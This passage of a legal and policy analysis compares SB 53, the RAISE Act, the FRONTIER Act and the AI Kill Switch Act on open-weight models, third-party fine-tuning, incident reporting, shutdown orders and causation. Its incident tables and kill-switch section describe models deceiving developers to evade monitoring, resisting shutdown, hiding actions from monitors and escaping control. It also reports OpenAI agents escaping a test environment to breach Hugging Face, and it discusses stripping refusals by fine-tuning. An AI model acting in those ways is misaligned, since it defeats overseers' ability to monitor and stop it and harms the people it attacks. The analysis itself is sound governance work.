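| Content of the report | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| A way to contact the developer | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
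| The developer's website | All frontier developers | Not listed |
| Release date, languages and types of output | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Intended uses and general restrictions on use | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Any substantial modification | Not listed | All frontier developers |
| Catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and other steps taken under the developer's framework | Large developers, in summary | In practice large developers, since only they must have a framework |
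| How far third parties took part in the assessment | Large developers | All frontier developers |

New York's amended RAISE Act, which borrows much of California's text, requires essentially the same report as SB 53.

Neither list includes how the model behaves after fine-tuning or how easily someone could remove its safeguards. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have come closer. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, developers whose deployment would pose a catastrophic risk would have had to publish their reasons for deploying the model anyway, how they reached the decision, and the limits of the assessments behind it. That explanation would have been most useful for an open-weight release, which the developer cannot reverse, but the duty was no longer in the bill by September.

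The laws partly cover later modification. They define catastrophic risk partly by what the developer's *deployment* of a model may contribute to, and deployment includes making the model available for modification. If company A, from the earlier example, publishes its weights, and it is foreseeable that someone will cheaply remove the model's refusals and use it to build a biological weapon, that is a catastrophic risk of A's own release. The risk must involve a frontier model, but an altered general-purpose copy would probably still qualify because it has all the original training behind it, even if the person who altered it is not a frontier developer. The definition excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute, but it has no matching exclusion for fine-tuning.

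A large developer must therefore have a framework for a category of risk that includes modification, but SB 53 leaves the testing up to the developer. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers have to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. SB 1047 would have required tests for the risks of derivatives, and reasonable care to make harms traceable to the right model. SB 53 doesn't specifically require a base developer to fine-tune its model before release to test the effects. After release, the developer doesn't have to examine the versions that others make, keep a list of them or help anyone identify which version caused a harm. Companies may still promise some of this in their own frameworks.

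SB 53 prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. If developer A's engineers had removed its model's refusals in an afternoon of fine-tuning, A could not tell the public that its safeguards would survive fine-tuning. But SB 53 would not require A to test whether they do.

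The FRONTIER Act could require more. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, which could include tests of fine-tuned copies. The bill also sets a substantive standard for its top tier of very large developers. A licensed outside organization would judge whether such a developer's safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The organization would have to send a supplemental report within seven days if new information led it to conclude that an earlier favorable finding no longer held. Evidence that third parties had fine-tuned a published model into something much more dangerous could lead to that conclusion. Of the provisions in these measures, this comes closest to a continuing check on what others do with a model, but it would not apply to A, which is too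 small.

### "Substantial modification" in the FRONTIER Act

SB 53 leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. This creates a problem if a company sells access to a model for a year and then publishes the weights. Publication changes the risk, but the model is not new and its weights are unchanged, so the company could argue that it owes no new report.

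The FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in deployment that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, and includes releasing weights as an example. A would therefore have to publish a new report, listing any risk assessments it had made under its framework, before or when it released the weights.

In two of the bill's three examples, releasing weights and enabling fine-tuning, the "modification" is the base developer's decision to let other people modify the model. The versions they produce trigger no duties for the base developer. If A starts a fine-tuning service and a thousand customers use it, A must file one report, on the service. SB 53 is less clear, because A trains each customer's version on its own servers and then makes it available to the customer. That looks like deploying a modified model, although requiring a thousand separate reports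 would be absurd.

The federal definition has the opposite weakness to California's. If A retrained its model on virology papers and offered it through the same interface, changing the weights but not the manner of deployment, it would owe a report only if the retrained model counted as a new model or its extra knowledge as a new feature. Under SB 53 this is the easier case, since the retrained model is plainly a modified version and the only question is whether the change is substantial.

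Whether a change "necessitates" a risk assessment is also a matter of opinion. The Under Secretary would have up to 180 days after enactment to issue the criteria, but the bill does not delay the reporting duty until then, so developers would at first have to decide for themselves which changes were substantial. This would matter most to very large developers, because a substantial modification is one of the events that would allow the Under Secretary to order an extra outside assessment.

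The same criteria would affect which models the bill covers, because its compute count also refers to substantial modification. A company might train a model with 9×10^25 FLOP and later give it another 2×10^25 of general training, without changing how customers reach it. The total, 1.1×10^26, is over the threshold. The state laws count "material modifications", which would surely include the extra training. Under the federal bill, the company could argue that this training was neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning, and that it was not a substantial modification because the deployment had not changed. If that argument succeeded, the model's count would stay at 9×10^25 and the bill would not cover it.

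The drafters may have dropped the states' phrase because the bill uses "material modification" to mean a significant change to a company's framework. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* adds to the confusion by describing the count as the original training run plus "any subsequent substantial modification", without mentioning fine-tuning. The simplest fix would be to use a separate term for changes that use training compute. Otherwise, officials writing rules about reports could accidentally change what the whole act covers.

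### Which events a developer must report

After release, a frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the government. California lawmakers greatly narrowed the definition of these incidents between July and September 2025, and the FRONTIER Act restores part of what they removed.

| Type of incident | SB 53, July draft | SB 53, final text | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, modification of or removal of model weights | Always | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Always |
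| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Always | Always | Always |
| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death, injury or financial damage | If it causes death or bodily injury | Always |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | Always | If it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | If it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

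The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would give developers 72 hours to report an incident, as New York does, instead of California's 15 days. The 72 hours would start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California and the federal bill both shorten the deadline to 24 hours for an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must report such an incident to the police, although California also allows a report to another suitable authority instead.

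For open-weight models, the duty to report incidents depends largely on the word "unauthorized". Suppose A publishes its weights under a license that lets anyone alter them, and a student removes the model's refusals and posts the result. A authorized the alteration in advance, so it is not an incident under either measure, however dangerous the new version is. If someone then uses the student's version to poison ten people, A probably still has nothing to report. Ten victims are too few for a catastrophic risk, and nobody lost control of the model, because it did what its user told it to do.

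If the same version helps to poison sixty people, however, A would have to report the incident once it learned that its release had materially contributed, provided that the model had given help that was not already publicly available. Harm from a catastrophic risk is an incident whether or not anyone broke a license. The licensed modification of an open model can therefore lead to a reportable incident in this way, but only if more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or damage exceeds $1 billion.

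If A's terms had prohibited removing the safeguards, the student's work would arguably have been an unauthorized modification. Under SB 53, this would matter only if someone died or was hurt. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could count as an incident immediately, and A could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day it failed to report. A company could avoid that risk by giving everyone permission to remove the safeguards, which is presumably the opposite of what the bill's sponsors want. A court might well avoid this result by reading "unauthorized" to mean interference with the developer's own copies, as the neighboring words about access and exfiltration suggest. Rep. Trahan's office omits modification from its summary of the definition, which is some evidence that the sponsors were thinking mainly of theft.

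How loss of control applies to open models is just as uncertain. A developer that deliberately gives away its weights has not lost control of them in the ordinary sense, but both measures define catastrophic risk to include a model evading the control of its developer *or user*. If a stranger's copy, running as an agent, escaped the stranger's control and disabled a hospital's computers, injuring a patient, it would be reasonable to call this a loss of control. It is less clear that A would have to report it, because the duty covers incidents involving the developer's own frontier models, and neither text explains whether a copy altered by someone else still counts as one.

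Neither measure requires a developer to look for incidents. The base developer can monitor versions on its own servers, but it would usually hear about incidents involving other versions from researchers, journalists or the police. Members of the public can report incidents to the state or, under the federal bill, to the Under Secretary, but officials do not have to review these reports.

### Security for weights that are still private

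The security provisions stop at publication too. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how it protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized modification or transfer. The FRONTIER Act says "nonpublic" instead. The two terms differ in the common case where a developer sends its weights to a customer, such as a hospital chain, under a confidential contract. The weights are still nonpublic, but the developer might say that it has released them. For an open-weight model the terms don't differ, and neither measure requires any protection once the weights are on the internet.

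Duties to protect model weights sensibly end once the developer publishes them, since there is no point in guarding a file that anyone may download. A company that keeps its weights private must describe its defenses, follow that description and, under the FRONTIER Act, report any theft. A company that publishes the same weights on the first day has none of these duties for that model afterwards. Its assessment before release should still cover the risk of publishing, which makes the lack of a requirement to test fine-tuned copies more important.

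### How the shutdown duty disappeared from SB 53

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down every model copy they controlled, a requirement that SB 53 never included. In July 2025 Wiener agreed to a committee amendment that would have required large developers to disclose whether they could fully shut down a model during a critical incident. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that this would apply only to developers that kept control of their models.

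The September analysis no longer lists even this disclosure among the contents of a framework. Its list of concessions to the bill's opponents mentions only that lawmakers had simplified the disclosure requirements, and does not name this change. A large developer must still describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and it may choose to mention shutdown there. The July version would have required companies to write perhaps a paragraph. It would also have made an open-model publisher's position visible, since its framework would have lacked a statement that its competitors had to make.

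### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

A year later, shutdown reappeared in a bill in Congress as a government power. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The Secretary first issues a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, and must give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent. This order lasts up to 45 days. Within the first ten days, the developer can apply for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on current facts. Violations carry civil penalties of up to $10 million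 a day, and anyone who willfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The threshold for an "imminent catastrophic risk" may be lower than it sounds. The bill defines the term as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. On a literal reading, the Secretary would need to show only that such a risk exists now, even if no disaster is close. A court would probably expect something more urgent, given the word "imminent" and the severity of the power.

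An order would also apply to versions of the model, in broader terms than SB 1047's definition of derivatives. Unless the order provides otherwise, it would cover any model made by altering the original weights. The bill mentions fine-tuning, merging with another model, pruning (removing parts of the network) and quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save memory). The order would also cover models developed after it was issued and trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, as in distillation.

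But an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and "acts in concert or participation with" them in the restricted activity. The phrase resembles the federal rule on injunctions, under which courts generally cannot bind outsiders who act independently. So a start-up that downloaded A's weights last spring and has had no dealings with A since can keep running its version, even though the order covers that version.

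The Secretary could try to serve a separate order on the start-up, but only if it is itself a frontier developer. That depends on whether a modifier's compute total includes the base model's, which is unsettled. If it does, the Secretary could in principle serve an order on anyone who had fine-tuned a copy, even a student with a rented computer, but almost none of these people would qualify if only their own compute counts.

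### The House kill switch bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a different proposal on 23 July 2026, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, places the kill-switch duty on whoever operates a system and offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, whether or not that company trained the model. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) instead describes the bill as requiring developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down.

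A system is covered only if training it took computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing cloud prices and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The text does not specify whether to use prices at the time of training or current prices. A's model cost $150 million to train but would cost only $60 million now, so it is covered only if prices at the time of training apply.

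The Department of Homeland Security would require covered companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which includes a system resisting a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor or escaping control, as well as unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. After such an incident, the department could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The maximum penalty for defying an order would be $20 million a day.

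Linking the duty to operation suits modified models in one respect, because the duty falls on the company that can shut the model down. If a cloud company hosted a fine-tuned version of A's open weights and earned $500 million from it, the cloud company would be required to have the off switch. But the incidents in the bill mostly involve systems that misbehave on their own. When someone removes a model's refusals and uses it for an attack, the model is doing what its operator wants. The department could act only if the attack counted as unintended because the original developer had not wanted it. The words "a developer or operator" allow that reading but do not require it.

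Two days before the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where people share open models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, but the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would extend to internal use.

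*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who may order a shutdown, what it would turn off and what would justify it. H.R. 9917 is fairly clear about who would give the order, but much less clear about what it would turn off when copies of the same model are running in many places. The annual rulemaking on which companies and systems the bill covers must take into account how developers make weights available, so the department might eventually address this, but it could not give a company the ability to switch off someone else's computer.

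The two bills would also conflict if both passed as introduced. The FRONTIER Act makes its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier developer's model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that procedure, which H.R. 9917 does not. A developer that received a Homeland Security order could argue that the order was really about imminent risk and therefore unenforceable. Neither bill has passed. Broadband Breakfast reported at the end of November that H.R. 9917 was still in the Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted to pass it before the session ended. Trahan had outlined a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November but had not yet published its text.

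### What an order could do about downloaded weights

Suppose A sells access to its model and has also published the weights, and the model meets the kill switch bill's cost test. An order would affect some copies very differently from others.

| Copy | FRONTIER Act order served on A | Order under H.R. 9917 |
|---|---|---|
| A's own hosted service | Can suspend it | Can shut it down if A earned at least $500 million from it |
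| Customers' fine-tuned versions on A's servers | Can suspend them | Can shut them down on the same condition |
| A's official download page | Can stop further downloads | Probably no effect, since a download is not a hosted service |
| A version that a large cloud company hosts | Binds the company only if it acts in concert with A | Can shut it down if the company earned at least $500 million from it |
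| A small start-up's modified version | No effect unless the start-up acts in concert with A | No effect, because its revenue is too low |
| A copy on a private person's computer | No effect unless that person acts in concert with A | No effect |

Critics and supporters of SB 1047 argued about the copies in the last two rows. Neither bill would do much about these copies once they exist, but the FRONTIER Act could still prevent them. It lets the Secretary restrict deployment "through particular means or channels of access", so an order could allow A to sell access to its model but forbid it to publish the weights. SB 1047 had a similar ban on releasing a model at unreasonable risk, but it would have applied automatically. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to notice the danger and issue an order first, then keep renewing it to keep the weights offline.

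Officials might not get the chance to act before a developer releases a model's weights. They could have some warning about the biggest companies, because large developers would send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use of their models about every three months, and very large developers would be under continuing outside assessment. For other developers, officials would learn of a planned release from the transparency report, which a developer may publish at the same time as the weights.

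## How companies' safety frameworks deal with later modification

While the federal bills are pending, the main written limits on open-weight releases are those developers set for themselves. SB 53 gives those limits some legal force by requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it. The law leaves most of the framework's content to the developer. Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers* says developers must "develop and commit to their own plan" for balancing risks and benefits.

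Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) lists the topics that safety frameworks must cover, and fine-tuning by third parties is not among them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) includes how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

### Testing an altered copy before release

A developer can test the model it plans to publish or a copy it has altered as an attacker might. The results can differ greatly, because further training can remove a model's refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticized other developers for estimating harm from how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, citing 2024 reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3.

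The study by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI helped the company decide to publish gpt-oss, its open-weight models of August 2025. They altered the larger model to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who was technically skilled and could spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk category OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was not close to a dangerous level there.

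Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. Overall it scored below o3, which OpenAI had already placed below "High", the level at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. In biology it was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by a small margin. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In further biology tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web access. They concluded that the release might increase the biological capabilities of open models, but only slightly.

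When OpenAI compared a modified gpt-oss with rival models, it did not modify the rivals in the same way, and it acknowledges that it therefore underestimated what an attacker could get from them. The comparison may make gpt-oss look more dangerous, relative to its rivals, than it was.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states as a general principle that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should test a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the model. But the card describes only one release and does not commit OpenAI to run the same tests on the next one. It also appeared before SB 53 took effect.

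Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has a similar rule, which carries more legal weight there. Meta announced version 2 of the framework on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under the framework, the tests for cyber risk depend on how Meta plans to use or release the model.

| Planned use or release | What Meta tests for cyber risk |
|---|---|
| Internal use and continued development | The base model |
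| Meta's own apps, and paid access for other companies' software | Also the model with added tools and software |
| A service through which customers can fine-tune the model | Also the model after further training |
| Open weights | The same as for a fine-tuning service |

For both fine-tuning services and open-weight releases, Meta promises to train the model in the dangerous field to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. Meta could still decide differently in the two cases, because it judges its safeguards in the setting where people will use the model. On its own servers, it can screen customers and close accounts, so it might approve a fine-tuning service but reject an open-weight release of the same model.

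A company that never publishes its models' weights also has a reason to test altered copies, since someone might steal the weights. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since revised, evaluators were to assume that theft was possible, test models without their safety training, and consider what a realistic attacker could gain from fine-tuning.

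### What would stop a release

Meta rates a model's risk before adding safeguards. The rating is "high" if deployment could substantially contribute to one of the framework's disaster scenarios, such as a small group with little expertise making a known biological weapon. Meta may then deploy the model only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". A "critical" rating can also restrict further development. It applies, for example, if a model would uniquely make a scenario possible and no safeguard could prevent this given how Meta plans to release the model.

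To assess cybersecurity risk, Meta first gives a model ten attempts at each of a series of simple hacking challenges. If the model's success rate reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and does not deploy it until more realistic tests are complete. Successfully attacking a simulated corporate network once without setting off the standard defenses could then be enough to confirm the rating.

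The biology standard relies more on refusals. As an illustration, Meta says a model with a high rating should refuse or respond safely to at least 80 percent of requests in a test called BioTIER, and to 40 percent when testers use common techniques to get around its safeguards. Those scores can't be enough on their own for open weights. Safeguards must also withstand attacks that are realistic for the type of release, and for open weights Meta includes attacks that involve further training.

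Suppose company A from the earlier example had adopted Meta's framework and found that a fine-tuned copy of its model gave competent help with a biological weapon. A could still sell access to the model through filters that worked, but it could publish the weights only if it had a safeguard that survived fine-tuning. SB 1047 would have required something close to this, except that under the framework A's own executives would decide whether the model's help was "substantial" and whether the safeguards were sufficient.

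OpenAI and Meta also use different baselines. Because a developer can do little after it has published a model's weights, Wallace and colleagues particularly emphasized how much gpt-oss would add to the dangerous abilities already available. Meta's framework covers outcomes that people could not bring about with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", so other companies' AI models don't raise its baseline.

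The difference would matter if three companies had already published models that could give competent advice on weapons after cheap fine-tuning. A fourth such model might look acceptable on OpenAI's comparison because it would add little risk, though OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss reached "High" in absolute terms. Under Meta's framework, the fourth model would still be high-risk. If companies judged each release only by what it adds, the danger could grow in small steps, with no company responsible for much of it. Meta's baseline avoids this but could lead a company to withhold a model even when doing so protects hardly anyone.

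### Meta's release of Muse Spark Open

Meta published the weights of a large model for coding and agent work on 15 October 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the company gave the model extra safety training because open weights raise particular considerations. It also says that the model met the release thresholds in the company's "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", and it encourages developers to fine-tune the model.

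Meta does not say in the announcement whether it tested a copy that it had trained to be dangerous, which it promised in its April framework to do for weight releases. Such a test would be more informative than the extra safety training, which further training might undo. Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon". The delay does not by itself suggest a violation of SB 53, because a model card can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information. If the framework that Meta named in October has replaced the April one, Meta's legal obligations depend on the newer wording.

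Meta had already published a risk report on an earlier, closed version of the model. The red-team tests in that report, the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, concentrated on prompts that get around the model's refusals and on misuse of the model as an agent. These tests suit a closed model, but they can't show what happens when someone retrains it. Meta accordingly promises in its April framework to update the report when a closed model becomes open. For Meta, this closes the gap that SB 53 may leave when a company publishes the weights of a model it already sells.

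Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang referred to security and performance. This leaves unclear whether the framework's thresholds would have blocked an open release or Meta simply preferred to sell access.

### Compliance and enforcement in the first year

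SB 53 does not generally exempt foreign developers, since its definition of a frontier developer does not depend on where a company is based. Alibaba's revenue far exceeds the $500 million threshold for large developers, but the lack of a framework would not by itself prove a violation as long as outsiders don't know how much compute went into Qwen. A smaller Chinese laboratory could publish one of the strongest open models and still fall below the revenue threshold. If the model passed the compute threshold, the laboratory would have to publish a basic transparency report but not a framework.

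California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lets only the Attorney General sue for penalties under SB 53. No such lawsuit appears to have become public by early December 2026. This does not show that every developer has complied, because the Attorney General could be investigating privately.

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, California said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This is consistent with the final text, which counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. According to Pho, Wiener thinks choosing the narrower law over SB 1047 was a mistake. The case did not involve a third-party modifier, but if a stranger's altered copy of an open model broke into a company in the same way and nobody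 was hurt, the base developer would also have no loss of control to report.

More official information should follow from January 2027, when the Attorney General and California's Office of Emergency Services begin their anonymized reporting under the law (Kilpatrick, 2025).

### When a framework does not mention modification

A large developer can incur a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to publish a compliant document, making a prohibited false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident or failing to follow its own framework. Lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

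Under SB 1047, A could have paid up to $15 million (10 percent of the cost of its training run) for a first violation, but only if the violation had caused harm or created an imminent danger. Under SB 53, A can be penalized for breaking a promise even if neither occurs, but the penalty is smaller and A decides what to promise.

Suppose A publishes its weights without testing a fine-tuned copy. Its legal position depends mostly on how it worded its framework.

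| What A's framework contains | Likely result under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| A promise to test a fine-tuned copy before releasing weights | A has violated its own framework |
| A statement that A may test fine-tuned copies | Probably no violation |
| A statement that A does not test fine-tuned copies | Probably no violation |
| Nothing about modification | Probably no violation, unless a court finds the framework incomplete |

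The last case, in which A publishes weights but describes only tests of the unaltered model, is the hardest. The Attorney General could argue that A's framework isn't a "compliant document", because a framework must cover catastrophic risk from deployment, and SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for modification. A has therefore arguably left out the main risk of its release. A would reply that the law requires a developer to describe how it approaches the listed topics and does not prescribe any particular test.

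A probably has the better argument if its framework describes a serious assessment of open release that happens not to include fine-tuning. Its argument would be much weaker if the framework treated every model as though it would stay on A's servers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the final bill removed the Attorney General's rulemaking power, so no California official can settle the point by regulation.

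This arrangement gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. Meta's framework says the company "will" train a model in dangerous fields before releasing its weights, which is specific enough to enforce. Elsewhere it says Meta "may" fine-tune models or "typically" repeats its tests, and a prosecutor could do little with either word. Developers can also withdraw a promise, though Inside Global Tech explains that they must publish a material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. A company could apparently drop its promise to test altered copies, release the weights the next day and explain the change three weeks later. Its transparency report would still have to summarize the assessments it had made.

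Meta says in its framework that minor changes to a model, including fine-tuning, "remain subject to at least equivalent mitigations", but it does not specify who makes the changes. If the clause covered changes that third parties make to their own copies, Meta would have promised mitigations it could not deliver, and anyone who removed Muse Spark Open's refusals could put the company in breach. A court would probably limit the clause to Meta's own changes, since the nearby provisions concern Meta's tests and reports.

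The independent auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 would face the same limits. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but if the company promised no tests on altered copies, the auditor may have nothing to check on that subject.

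## When harm from a modified model is traced back to its original developer

A company's compliance with its own safety framework does not determine whether its model is used in a disaster, so each of these measures needs language connecting any disaster to something the developer did. That language matters most when one third party has modified a published model and another has misused it, because the original developer's release is then only an early step toward the harm.

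### What the causal words decide

In SB 53, phrases such as "materially contribute" are part of the definition of catastrophic risk, which mainly determines what a large developer's framework must address, which assessments it must summarize and which incidents it must report. They don't determine who pays for harm, and the full text, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains no penalty for contributing to a catastrophe. If company A's published model contributed to 200 deaths, but A had kept its promises and reported on time, A would owe nothing under SB 53. Victims keep whatever claims they have under other laws.

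In SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, similar words also limited what a developer could release.

| Measure | Causal test | What the test helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | "Caused or materially enabled" | Which risks the developer must test for and guard against, and whether it may release the model |
| RAISE Act, as passed | "Caused or materially enabled", with three more conditions if another person inflicted the harm | The same, and which incidents it must report |
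| SB 53 and RAISE as amended | "Materially contribute" | Which risks the developer must address and disclose, and which incidents it must report |
| FRONTIER Act | "Materially contribute" | The same as SB 53, and when officials may restrict a model |

Even under SB 1047, a developer would not have had to pay just because its model had enabled a disaster. The Attorney General would first have had to prove a violation, such as a failure to take reasonable care, and could then have recovered damages, including punitive damages. The bill listed four considerations, none of them conclusive, for judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it had followed that protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks.

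The original RAISE Act provided for civil penalties and court orders but not damages. According to *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the bill, the state could have penalized a company for inadequate precautions even if no critical harm had resulted.

### "Caused or materially enabled" in SB 1047

Under SB 1047, the harm had to be caused or materially enabled both by a covered model or a derivative and by the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of a model. A copy altered by a third party could meet the first requirement, but the second protected the original developer if its release had made no real difference.

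The bill did not define "materially enabled". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would often ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", meaning that the malicious actor would not have caused the harm without that act.

That test is easiest to apply when one model is far more capable than anything else available, and harder when several companies have published similar models. If a terrorist group used company A's model but could have done as well with any of three other companies' models, A could argue that its release changed nothing. Each of the other three could have made the same argument if the group had used its model instead. A court might have rejected an argument that excused everyone, but the bill had no rule for this situation.

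### The three conditions in the original RAISE Act

The June 2025 text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm qualified only if a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model caused or materially enabled it. It also had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI model that, with no meaningful human intervention, committed what would be a serious crime.

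New York then added a rule that SB 1047 did not have. A harm that "an intervening human actor" inflicted would count as the result of the developer's activities only if it met all three of these conditions:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
- The other person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities.
- A different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated that conduct.

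The first condition excludes trivial help, such as correcting the spelling in an attacker's emails. A model that worked out how to grow and spread a pathogen would probably be a substantial factor in an attack.

The second condition is difficult to apply to rare disasters. When A publishes its weights, it can be almost certain that someone will remove the model's refusals. There might be a 1 percent chance that someone then uses the altered copy to kill a hundred people. If "probable" means more likely than not, that attack does not meet the condition, even though the bill was meant to address this kind of risk. The bill did not define "probable consequence", so a court could have read it more loosely, as a consequence that would not be surprising.

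The first version, which the New York State Senate printed in March 2025, had a test that was easier to meet. A harm counted if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the other person to inflict it. A release that raised the chance of an attack from almost nothing to 1 percent could have qualified. By June lawmakers had replaced this test with the three conditions.

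The third condition is hard to apply to open-weight models because it is unclear whether keeping the weights private counts as a security measure or safety protocol. If it does, A could have prevented almost any misuse of a downloaded copy by keeping the weights private. If only safeguards that A could have built into the published model count, A might argue that none would have survived fine-tuning, so none could have prevented the attack. The act's ban on releases with an unreasonable risk of critical harm relied on the same definition, so on this narrower reading, the developer of a model that nobody could make safe would have had the best argument that the ban did not apply. A court would probably have rejected that result, since the ban existed to stop such releases.

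The Future of Privacy Forum compared these conditions with SB 53 but misstated the third. It said the harm must be one that could not have been reasonably prevented, whereas the bill required that it could have been.

### What replaced the clause in March 2026

The chapter amendment repealed the article that contained the intervening-actor clause and substituted a new article based on SB 53. The New York State Assembly's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no special test for harm that another person inflicts, and its definition of catastrophic risk is the same as California's. The amendment also removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases, as Cooley explains, so the causal test no longer affects which models a developer may release.

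The clause seems to have disappeared in the general rewrite. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the governor's opening proposal was almost identical to SB 53. This does not show that anyone rejected the clause on its merits.

New York kept a related provision from the original act, under which a large developer may argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm. The provision does not specify when this argument should succeed. Because a developer owes no compensation under the amended act, the provision is mostly a precaution against someone using the act to argue that the developer alone is responsible.

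Governor Hochul wrote in her December 2025 signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine reproduces, that a developer reporting an incident involving a model modified by "an unaffiliated third party" could describe the limits of its knowledge in the report. This suggests she thought base developers might sometimes have to report incidents involving other people's versions of their models. The amended act omits the memo's sentence about modified models. It requires a developer to report incidents involving "its frontier models", and whether that includes a copy modified by a third party remains uncertain.

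The law firm Burgher Gray objected in *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) that the memo did not solve the problem of incidents that are hard to diagnose quickly. A developer could be accused of inaccuracy if it reported early, or miss the 72-hour deadline if it waited. The amended act helps by letting a developer correct its first report later. But if the incident involves a third party's modified copy, the developer may never obtain the logs or the altered weights, however long it has to investigate.

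### "Materially contribute" and the exclusions

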